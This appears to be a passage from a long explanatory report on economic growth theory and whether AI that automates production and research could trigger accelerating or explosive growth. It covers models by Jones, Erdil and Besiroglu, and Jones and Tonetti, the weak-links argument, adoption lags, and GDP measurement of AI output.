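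Jones's model predicts that growth in the richest countries will slow as their research workforces stop expanding, unless something takes the place of researchers. If income per person still grew by 2% a year for decades after the expansion stopped, without machines doing much of the research, the link between people and ideas would be weaker than the theory requires.

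## Whether AI could restart the acceleration

Before about 1880, extra output supported extra people, and some of those people had new ideas. AI could restore that link if it did the work that people do now, because an economy could then spend part of its output on building more AI workers and researchers. Open Philanthropy illustrates this by imagining that Google announces robots that can do any human job for less than a person costs. The labour force would then consist of people plus robots, and the number of robots could rise as fast as factories could build them.

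Machines that make goods and machines that do research affect growth differently, so it helps to add them to the model one at a time.

### Machines that replace workers

Capital means machines, buildings, computers and other equipment. At present it is useful mainly in combination with people. Giving every office worker a laptop raises output, but a second and third laptop each add very little. A common formula for the whole economy is

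output = A·K^(1/3)·L^(2/3)

where K is capital, L is the number of workers and A is technology. Doubling K with the same workforce raises output by only 26%, yet there is now twice as much capital to maintain and replace. Investment alone therefore can't keep an economy growing.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below one, the scarce input limits the whole. Trammell and Korinek put it at no more than one for capital and labour today. Good enough AI could push it above one, and capital could then drive growth by itself. In their simplest case, machines replace people completely:

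output = A·K + B·L

Suppose a machine produces output worth 40% of its own cost each year, the economy reinvests half of its output in new machines, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. Once machines do nearly all the work, output grows by 10% a year without any new technology. If better technology then doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 30%. Growth accelerates for as long as the machines keep improving.

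Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, worked out how cheap AI workers would have to be for explosive growth. They assumed no technical progress at all and an economy that invests in both AI workers and ordinary capital. On US figures, output grows by more than 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. Their best guess was that matching a human brain takes 10^15 computer operations a second, which cost about $15,000 per worker at the time. At that price a saving rate of 20% is enough, and Western countries have often saved that much.

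The answer depends heavily on the cost of each AI worker. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, each AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. If each worker instead needs a $100,000 industrial robot on top of the original $15,000, the required saving rate is 83%. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, as it has in recent AI chips, computing costs would fall tenfold in less than six years, which would solve the first problem. Robot bodies may not get cheaper nearly as fast.

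Erdil and Besiroglu also concede that adding workers is an odd way to make people richer. A world with twice as many people and twice as much of everything is no better off per person. But AI workers would produce without consuming, so existing people would have to want far more of what the economy already makes. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that demand has plenty of room to grow, because giving everyone the living standard of their country's richest residents would multiply output many times.

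Automation also doesn't depend on machines getting cheaper. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines can do all work at some fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make them cheaper than workers. They also consider a case where a resource in fixed supply, such as land, earns 5% of all income. Growth then stops accelerating but can still be very fast. Each percentage point of technical progress supports about 1.5 points of output growth today with a constant workforce, but would support 20 points with full automation and a 5% share for land. Technical progress of 1.3% a year, which now gives growth of about 2%, would then give 26%.

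### Machines that also do research

Once AI can do research as well, output can buy better technology in addition to more workers. Whether growth then speeds up depends on two numbers. The first, d, is the percentage by which output rises when every production input that money can buy rises by 1%. The second, r, is the percentage by which technology eventually improves after a lasting 1% increase in research effort. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth accelerates if

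r + d > 1

Suppose output doubles and the economy spends the extra in the usual proportions. Doubling the purchasable inputs multiplies output by 2^d. Doubling research effort multiplies technology, and therefore output, by a further 2^r. If r and d add up to more than 1, output more than doubles, which is more than enough to fund the next doubling.

r already accounts for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be 0.32, based on measurements by Bloom and colleagues, so doubling research effort raises technology by only about 25%. The table applies the condition to different degrees of automation, holding the human population constant. Where people still do the research, r counts as zero because extra output can't buy more researchers.

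| What machines can do | d | r | Sum | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither production nor research | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | slows unless the number of people rises |
| Research only | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.65 | slows, perhaps after a spurt |
| Production only | 1 | 0 | 1 | steady, possibly fast |
| Both | 1 | 0.32 | 1.32 | accelerates |
| Both, but with important inputs that money can't buy | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.92 | slows |

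In the fourth row, doubling inputs and research effort multiplies output by 2.5, so the condition holds. In the last row, it multiplies output by only 1.9, and each round of investment returns less than the one before. The threshold between these two cases is d = 0.68.

The argument for d = 1 is that a firm could double its output by building an exact copy of its factory, with the same machines and AI workers. But the copy also needs land, energy and perhaps human staff, some of which may be impossible to increase, so d may be lower. Erdil and Besiroglu think the evidence puts d well above 0.68. If d is 1, any positive r is enough for growth to accelerate, so new ideas becoming harder to find could slow the acceleration but couldn't prevent it.

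However, meeting the condition doesn't by itself make growth explosive. If twice the research effort yields twice as many new ideas at any given time, the fourth row corresponds to a growth exponent B of about 0.24, less than half of Roodman's 0.55 for world output. Each doubling of output would then raise the growth rate by 18%. Starting from 3% a year, growth would take about 124 years to reach 30%. If cheap AI workers first lifted growth to 10%, it would take about 27 years from there. The chance of explosive growth this century therefore depends heavily on how cheap AI workers are when they arrive, as well as on whether r + d exceeds 1.

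The second row may be too pessimistic about research that improves AI itself. In the economy as a whole, a better technology has to raise output before there is money for more researchers. But if better software halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can immediately run twice as many.

Davidson and colleagues included this effect in their 2026 model. In the model, progress in one field of research helps the others, and rising output pays for more research in all of them. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, they fully automated software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors, and the model reached a singularity within six years. Tasks that resist automation did not prevent this as long as automation spread quickly enough.

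*Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating AI progress on its own: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for making more chips. For the wider economy to accelerate, AI also has to take over a large part of production.

### Estimates of the chance

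Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. Davidson multiplied a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one in three that growth then explodes. An appendix puts the overall chance at about 30%. The two figures are compatible because the first is only a minimum, and both account for the possibility that sufficiently advanced AI doesn't arrive in time. Erdil and Besiroglu, however, cite the 30% as Davidson's estimate of the chance of explosive growth if sufficiently advanced AI does arrive.

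Their own estimate does have that condition, because they measure explosive growth from the highest earlier level of world output, which excludes a rebound from a disaster. If AI that can do most or all human work arrives this century, they consider explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" (33% to 66% on their scale). They call any figure below 20% unreasonably low.

Erdil and Besiroglu reached their estimate by examining nine objections. They rated five of them "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth, meaning a probability of 10% to 33%, and four "very unlikely", meaning 1% to 10%. If the objections were independent, the chance that all nine fail would be between 9% and 57%, or 24% using the midpoint of each range. They settled on a higher range because they expect the objections to be correlated. They argue that if large numbers of AI systems turn out to be very good at solving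 problems, those systems will find ways around most obstacles. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the final probability depend on how useful vast amounts of machine intelligence would be, which Erdil and Besiroglu list as an open question.

They consider regulation one of the more serious obstacles, though they doubt it would hold for decades. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and restricting machinery exports. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually gave up.

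Slow automation could also keep growth from becoming explosive. If AI multiplies world output 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth averages only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think the slowest plausible transition would take 30 to 40 years. Over 40 years, growth would average 26% a year, still below their threshold for explosive growth, although they expect it to be fastest near the end, when machines take over the last human tasks.

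Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), tracks investment in more detail. Investment buys chips and better software, the resulting computing power automates a growing share of tasks, and automation raises output, some of which is reinvested in AI. Users can change the assumptions and see the effects. But the model leaves out technical progress outside AI, so AI can add to the labour force but can't speed up research in medicine, materials or other fields.

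Epoch AI left this out partly because including it would often make future output infinite, which the model's method of choosing the best investment plan can't handle. *GATE* is therefore closer to the "production only" row of the table than to a test of whether growth would keep accelerating. The omission could make the model's growth forecasts too low, and the lack of any limit on training data could make its forecasts of automation too early. Epoch AI also acknowledges that there is very little evidence for many of the model's most important numbers.

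Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect growth to rise and then level off. They argue that once machines can do all essential work, output could grow nearly as fast as general-purpose computing power, which they estimate grows by 20% to 30% a year. This would transform the economy within a generation but might not reach the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth. They assume there will be enough energy and hardware.

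### Using the models beyond the evidence

No economy has had machines that could replace its workers and researchers, so nobody has tested these models in the conditions they are supposed to describe. Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity while the research workforce was growing by a few per cent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu apply the result to a workforce that might grow tenfold in a few years. They admit to extrapolating models "beyond the regime in which they have been observed to work", and say this is one reason to avoid high confidence in explosive growth. They think it is equally unwise to be confident that growth won't explode.

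Open Philanthropy finds the objection about lack of confirmation partly convincing. In the models that best explain growth since 1900, higher output can't increase the supply of labour, but AI would change that. The evidence is weakest for the period before 1880, which most resembles an automated economy because higher output could increase the supply of labour then. For most of that period, the figures for output and population are little better than guesses.

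Erdil and Besiroglu reply that many kinds of models predict explosive growth once AI can replace labour. The models' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them assume that an AI worker is equivalent to some number of people and that more of these workers will keep adding to output or knowledge at a predictable rate.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) challenges that assumption for research. Under the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. This is hard to believe, since many important problems need someone who can see a solution. The paper therefore separates the range of research tasks AI can do from the amount of work it does per chip. Making a limited AI system run on fewer chips would increase the work done per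 chip without necessarily widening the range of tasks it can do.

### Why the forecast no longer follows from the curve

The economic models described here predict an acceleration only if someone invents machines that can replace people. Without such machines, Davidson thought growth would most likely slow. A hyperbola fitted to past output predicts an acceleration in either case. It doesn't take the machines into account, so it can't be used to predict whether they will arrive.

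Views about past growth and views about AI can therefore be combined in any way. Someone could agree with Garfinkel that growth may have changed only once, around the Industrial Revolution, and still expect AI to speed it up again, or accept Roodman's smooth acceleration but expect growth to slow because machines will never replace researchers. If larger populations produced faster technical progress in the past, it is more plausible that a larger population of AI systems doing research would too. But this supports only one step in the argument and doesn't indicate when growth would accelerate.

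The date has to come from forecasts of AI instead. Growiec and Prettner collected several forecasts of when AI will be able to do all economically valuable work. They range from 2027 in two detailed scenarios to 2047 in a survey of AI researchers, and the median on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2032 in April 2026. Roodman's median date for infinite output is also 2047, but this is a coincidence, because he calculated it from past economic growth and not from forecasts of AI.

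### Whether AI research is already speeding itself up

AI companies now use AI to build better AI, often called recursive self-improvement. Such a loop does not necessarily accelerate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which have long helped engineers design better chips. To accelerate, the loop has to be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of further improvements.

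Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure its strength. They asked whether AI progress would speed up even if companies stopped adding staff and computing power for training. It would do so if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- The improvement in algorithms from a 1% increase in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set this at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort had roughly tripled each year.
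- The increase in research effort from more capable AI, which they could not measure directly.
- The increase in AI capability from better algorithms. They estimate this at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many tests of AI.

The product exceeds 1 if the middle quantity is more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must make research more than about 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, successive versions of an Anthropic model.

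The actual gain appears to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a wider survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold. A twofold gain would be only about 4% per point.

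This suggests that the loop was not yet strong enough, but the conclusion depends on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. They also cite a newer estimate of tenfold, which covers all stages of building a model. If research effort still only triples each year, the newer estimate lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7% per point, and the 9% estimate exceeds it. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort produces less progress and the threshold is higher. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep increasing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

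Direct tests of AI's research ability have also had mixed results. Anthropic compared Claude models' choices about what to do next in AI research with human choices. The 2025 models' choices were better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time in April 2026. AI systems generally outperform people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster, but they often fail at complicated debugging. Optimisation problems favour AI because solutions are easy to check automatically.

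AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. By one estimate, final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, and experiments used most of the rest. If every promising idea needs a large experiment, doubling the number of AI researchers may mainly lengthen the queue for chips. Software progress can also stall when only part of the training process improves. If two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total needed falls by just under half. Further improvements to that process would then save almost no computing power.

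Expert forecasts differ widely. In a METR study from August 2025, AI experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective computing power, which counts both more chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. Clark's forecast describes a different event, which would not guarantee that the growth rate triples, because each improvement may still be harder to make than the last.

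Even a strong feedback loop inside AI companies might not spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills needed to improve algorithms from the broad skills needed for most other work. They think narrow skills are more likely to accelerate in the near term, because programs can quickly check results in software and mathematics. Feedback from running a hospital or a building site is slower and messier, and much of the work is physical. AI could therefore improve faster and faster while world output grew at about its present pace.

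## Tasks that stay slow and hold back the whole economy

Fast progress in a few kinds of work may do little for total output, however cheap that work becomes, if the economy also needs work that hardly improves. Economists call these essential, slow-improving tasks weak links. Kremer developed an early version of the idea in 1993. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, traces it partly to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, when cold weather made a few rubber seals brittle.

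In models where machines take over every task, no slow human tasks are left to hold back growth. It is harder to work out what happens to growth while some remain.

### How a slow task limits the total

The standard formula combines tasks in a way that lets the scarcest one dominate:

output = (task₁^((σ−1)/σ) + task₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks instead of between capital and labour. At σ = 0.5 both exponents equal −1, and the formula becomes

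1 ÷ output = 1 ÷ task₁ + 1 ÷ task₂ + …

Suppose there are only two tasks, and the economy produces an output of 1 by doing 2 units of each. If machines raise the first task tenfold, to 20 units, output rises to 1.82. If they raise it a millionfold, output rises to just under 2, and it can't go past 2 while the economy does only 2 units of the other task. If the elasticity of substitution between the tasks were instead one or more, making a single task infinitely productive would make total output infinite.

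To work out what a free task would add, one needs only its share s of total costs. Output rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 the outer exponent is 1. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1 ÷ 0.98, a gain of about 2%. If tasks worth half of GDP became free, output would double. The gain comes only once, and growth then depends on the remaining tasks.

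The table shows output as a multiple of today's level after various tasks become free:

| Tasks that become free | Share of GDP | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Work that people could do remotely on a computer | 33% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of the economy | 50% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

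The 33% figure for computer work comes from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* by Jones and Tonetti (2026), who assume that such work accounts for half of what the economy pays to labour. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, free computer work would raise GDP by slightly less than a fifth.

These figures are too low because they hold the amount of every other task fixed. Programmers whose work was automated would eventually move to other tasks. If all the people and equipment that free software released moved into the remaining tasks, the gain at σ = 0.5 would be 4% instead of 2%. If half of the economy were automated this way, output would quadruple instead of doubling. The gain from free computer work at σ = 0.3 would rise from 19% to 78%. Jones and Tonetti's full model lets workers move between tasks, so this problem affects only the simple examples.

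The case for a low elasticity between tasks rests partly on estimates of how easily capital can replace labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and newer work that puts it between 0.4 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because the estimates for capital and labour include cases where a firm moves a task from a person to a machine.

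The history of computing also suggests an elasticity below one, as we would expect from Quiggin's argument about the demand for computing if demand responds weakly to price. Chips now have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of US business income that goes to computers peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, because the price of computing power fell faster than its use grew.

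### What seventy years of automation suggest

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital don't explain. Jones and Tonetti wanted to know how much of its growth in the United States came from automation. In their model, either a worker or a machine can do a task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A firm switches to a machine at the point where the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The benefit comes later, because the machine keeps getting better and the worker hardly does. In symbols,

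TFP growth = baseline + k × m

where k is capital's share of income and m is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do. The baseline covers improvement in people and everything else that raises productivity. For American private business since 1950, the baseline is about −0.1% a year, k averages 35%, and m is about 3.6 percentage points a year. Together they give TFP growth of 1.2%, nearly all of it from machines.

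To get these numbers, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate the share of tasks that machines did in each decade. They first asked it to list, for each sector, at least 100 tasks that the sector has needed throughout the period and that people could in principle do. They then asked how far machines had taken over each task at roughly ten-year intervals. By ChatGPT's estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

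Jones and Tonetti next calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no new tasks. US TFP growth from 1950 to 2023 would have been 87% lower. Machines would have become far better at the third of tasks they already did, but those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero. Further improvement would then have added little. By this account, better machines keep raising growth only if they also take over new tasks.

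The 87% is sensitive to the assumptions. It drops to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1 and rises to 134% if the elasticity is 0.5. The higher figure would mean that productivity would have fallen without new automation. If machines took over tasks at half the speed that ChatGPT estimated, they would only have had to improve 0.1 points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. In their January draft, they called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

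For the future, they add a feedback loop between output and research like the one in the full-automation models, except that machines take over tasks gradually, in research as well as in production. The simulations start in 2020 and use two speeds of improvement:

- If machines keep improving 3.6 points a year faster than people, as in private business as a whole, growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with steady growth.
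- If machines everywhere improve 9.5 points faster than people, as in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential task always needs a person.

Jones (2026) has since raised the figures slightly in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay and talk that draw on the same model. Growth in the computing case now reaches 13% by 2040. The dates in that case also need adjusting because it begins with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the usual American rate. If the whole economy switched to the computing industry's pace now, the same path would reach infinity in the mid-2060s.

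Jones and Tonetti also modelled a case in which people must always do the last 3% of tasks. Growth then eventually falls back towards the rate at which people improve, which the model sets at 0.5% a year. But if automation continues at its past speed, there is no visible difference for about 75 years between this case and one in which machines eventually do everything. The belief that people will always do a few tasks is therefore little reason to forecast lower growth in the next few decades.

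### Which assumptions matter, and when

Whether growth eventually explodes in this model depends on how strongly the loop feeds itself. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula:

strength = (0.5% + x ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of output

Here x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If the strength exceeds 1, growth explodes in the long run. With output growing at 3% a year, an elasticity of 0.3 and the past automation rate of 1.7%, the strength is just under 1. With the computing industry's automation rate of about 4% instead, it is about 2.

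The past pattern is therefore almost exactly at the threshold between growth that levels off and growth that explodes. Jones and Tonetti's full calculation gives a strength of 0.95, at which growth would climb over a very long time to 19% a year. At 0.90, growth would level off at 9%. Raising the elasticity to 0.5, the value Jones and Tonetti used in January 2026, increases the strength to about 1.3, and growth eventually explodes.

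The nearer forecast has changed much less between versions. The predicted extra output by 2060 was 19% in January, 13% in March, and 15% in May. We can't tell from measurements whether this model ends in a singularity, but it predicts a gradual start at every elasticity the two economists have tried, as long as automation keeps its past pace. Faster automation changes the forecast at every date, so the dispute about the coming decades is mainly over how quickly machines will take over the tasks people still do.

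### Five conditions for double-digit growth

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way. They still consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4–5% a more reasonable baseline but stress that it isn't a forecast. By contrast, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested 10–15%, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has told people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s.

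Moll and Imas point out that nothing in standard growth theory forbids such rates. A textbook model produces them easily once machines replace labour. But they argue that five assumptions must all hold:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, instead of turning to things that still need human workers or scarce physical inputs.
- Somebody can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
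- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The assumption about spending is the weak-links argument from the buyer's side. Suppose half of all spending goes on goods that AI makes, and output of those goods grows by 30% a year while output of everything else grows by 2%. The economy at first grows by 16% a year. But the AI-made goods become relatively cheaper, and with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, their share of spending falls from a half to a tenth within nine years. The economy then grows by less than 5% a year, although output of AI-made goods is still growing by 30%.

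The slow part of such an economy might include what Moll and Imas call messy jobs. In *Take the messy job*, Owens (2026) reports on a book by three economists who argue that the messiest jobs, not the hardest, are the most likely to survive AI. Moll and Imas also mention "relational goods", which people value because another person provides them. A machine could become good at such work and still not attract the customers who pay for it.

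The condition about buyers matters because most people live on wages. In the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030, and nearly one in five people in cognitive jobs is unemployed. Owners of AI would receive much of the lost income. If they neither spent nor invested it, firms would have little reason to build capacity for explosive growth.

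Cyberattacks could do unusual harm in an economy with weak links. Jones notes that damage to one essential link can cut the output of the whole chain, so the benefits of AI may arrive more slowly than the risks. An attack on the financial system, for example, would stop firms whose work has nothing to do with banking.

A list of conditions that must all hold can make an outcome look less likely than it is. The five conditions here aren't independent, since AI that could automate most work would probably automate much of research as well. If they were independent and each had an 80% chance, the chance of all five would be only 33%. Automated research also isn't strictly necessary. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that cheap enough AI workers could push growth above 30% with no technical progress. Fast automation and continued spending on its products are closer to necessary.

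Moll and Imas also suggest thinking about how rich people will be in 15 years before guessing a growth rate. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles income in that time. Growth of 16.6% multiplies it by ten in 15 years and by a hundred in 30. This exercise is a good way to avoid using small-sounding percentages carelessly, but people's intuitions about it come from living with growth of about 2%, so they can't show that tenfold growth is impossible.

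Moll has also bet $40,000 that US output per person won't grow by at least 15% in any single year by the end of 2033. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Andrew Ho staked $200,000 on the same side. Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill together staked $60,000 on the other side.

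At those four-to-one odds, someone can expect to profit from betting on explosive growth if its chance is above 20%, and from betting against it if the chance is lower. The bet therefore doesn't show that either side is confident. It also doesn't quite test what Moll and Imas wrote, because growth of 12% would contradict their article, but Moll would still win the bet.

### Why adoption takes time

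Even after a machine can do a task, firms may take years to use it well. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to transform the economy. Jones points out that US income per person grew at a steady 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, engines, antibiotics, computers and the internet, none of which visibly changed the long-run growth rate. Jones suggests that each may have kept growth from slowing, in which case AI could be the latest invention needed to sustain 2%.

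That is the pessimistic reading, and Jones thinks faster growth is distinctly possible. Earlier technologies such as electricity couldn't decide what to invent or run a business, so their record can't rule out a different result from machines that do most human work. That record is better evidence of how long new technologies take to spread. Self-driving cars, for example, are still spreading more than 20 years after the US military research agency DARPA held a driverless race in 2005.

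Radiology shows how a job can survive the automation of its most visible task. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because machines would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Jones's explanation is that radiologists do more than read scans. When a machine speeds up one part of a job, the other parts become more valuable, and automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise its wages.

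Software provides a more recent test, since AI has improved faster at programming than at most other work. In a 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). Writing code is only one part of making a product that people use. Someone also has to choose what to build, check that it works and persuade customers to adopt it.

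The weak-links formula can reproduce the gap between coding and releases. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 180% increase in coding would raise releases by 30% if coding made up about 36% of the cost of a release. Even unlimited coding would raise releases by only 56%. This is a rough illustration, because 180% is the largest effect the researchers found and there are other explanations for the gap. Some of the extra code may have been worth little, and some may belong to products not yet ready for release.

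Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan generalise the argument about adoption in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended work, much as Cunningham and colleagues expect.

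In the July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, but allowed that recursive self-improvement could break the usual pattern. The claim that adoption will be slow is strongest for existing organisations, which have to change their rules, staff and equipment. New firms built around AI could avoid some of that delay, although they would still have to win customers and satisfy regulators.

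### Whether machines could reach the last tasks soon

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the two groups' disagreement largely to weak links. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports forecasts that AI will add from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade, depending on which jobs AI can automate, how much institutions slow it down and whether it automates innovation.

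In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor accepts Jones and Tonetti's model but disagrees with them about how fast automation will spread. The blogger argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the scarce input, and expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Other weak links, such as energy, would remain.

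The argument has force because the automation rate of 1.7% a year reflects machines built for particular jobs. After each combine harvester or welding robot, automating the next task required another invention. A system that can apply what it learns on one task to others could automate many of the remaining tasks at once. Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023 depending on the sector, would hardly show such a change.

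The evidence for robots by 2030 is much weaker. The blogger relies on METR's finding that AI can complete ever longer tasks, and assumes the trend will carry over from computers to the physical world. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include caring for a confused patient with dementia overnight, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Success at programming is weak evidence of when a machine will do these jobs safely at a reasonable price.

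Bayesian Investor also argues that some tasks, perhaps including dementia care and sport, could still be done by people without slowing growth, because an expanding industrial economy doesn't need them. That would hold for the output of steel or robots, but GDP includes everything people pay for. If families spend most of their income on care and live events, GDP can't grow much faster than those do.

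Large gains may also come before machines can do every task. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the default settings of the *GATE* model produce growth above 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and growth above 30% when it has automated roughly 50–70%. Epoch AI expected full automation to produce explosive growth, but was surprised by how early it appeared.

This is compatible with weak links because a one-off gain produces fast growth if it arrives quickly. Suppose machines take over tasks that account for 30% of costs and do them for free, and the people who did them move to other work. With an elasticity of 0.5, output roughly doubles. Growth is about 20% a year if the doubling takes four years, and less than 2% a year if it takes forty. The four-year burst would be explosive by some definitions, but it would end unless machines kept taking over more tasks.

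In a paper published by the Anthropic Institute, Korinek and colleagues show how much growth depends on the speed of automation. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and growth reaches 15% a year. Jones co-wrote the paper, so a forecaster can take weak links seriously and still think double-digit growth is possible if automation is fast enough.

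The elasticity may also differ for AI. Past estimates describe how firms responded to machines that could do only a limited range of tasks. Firms might redesign products and services around AI to avoid whatever remains expensive, much as online shops reduced the need for sales assistants. If the elasticity were 0.75 instead of 0.3, making half the economy free would multiply output by eight instead of 1.3.

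Jones and Tonetti's own choice of elasticity has moved in the opposite direction, from 0.5 in January to 0.3 in March, and a later version used 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor. These changes show how uncertain the value is. So far, the falling income share of computers supports an elasticity below one. Someone who expects AI to be different needs evidence from AI itself, such as a rising share of spending on it as its price falls. Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity rely on the same kind of substitution.

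### Gains that GDP leaves out

An economy could also gain more from AI than its official growth figures show. Kurzweil's complaint that GDP misses free online services applies to AI too. If someone uses a free chatbot to draft a contract instead of paying a lawyer $500, the lawyer's fee drops out of GDP and nothing replaces it, unless the customer spends the money on something else. Statisticians also often value public services by what they cost, so a teacher who becomes twice as effective with AI may add nothing to measured output.

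Business use of AI is also hard to see because GDP doesn't count it separately. When a car maker buys an AI service, GDP includes only the finished car, to avoid counting the service twice. The benefit appears only if the firm makes more cars, makes better ones or charges less. Statisticians then have to judge how much of any price change reflects a change in quality.

An estimate reported in Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, shows how much such judgements could matter. It puts the US "AI economy" at about $250 billion in revenue in 2025, and estimates that its real output, adjusted for quality, is growing by about 2,600% a year, or 27-fold. Revenue grew far more slowly because the price of each unit of AI work fell steeply.

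Measured growth then depends heavily on which year's prices statisticians use to add up output. Suppose a service accounts for 1% of spending, and in a year its output rises 27-fold while its price falls to a twenty-seventh of what it was. Spending on the service and everything else in the economy stay the same. Total output grows by 26% at last year's prices but by 1% at this year's. The United States uses a geometric average of the two methods, which gives 13%. If statisticians miss the improvement and treat the service as unchanged, measured growth is zero.

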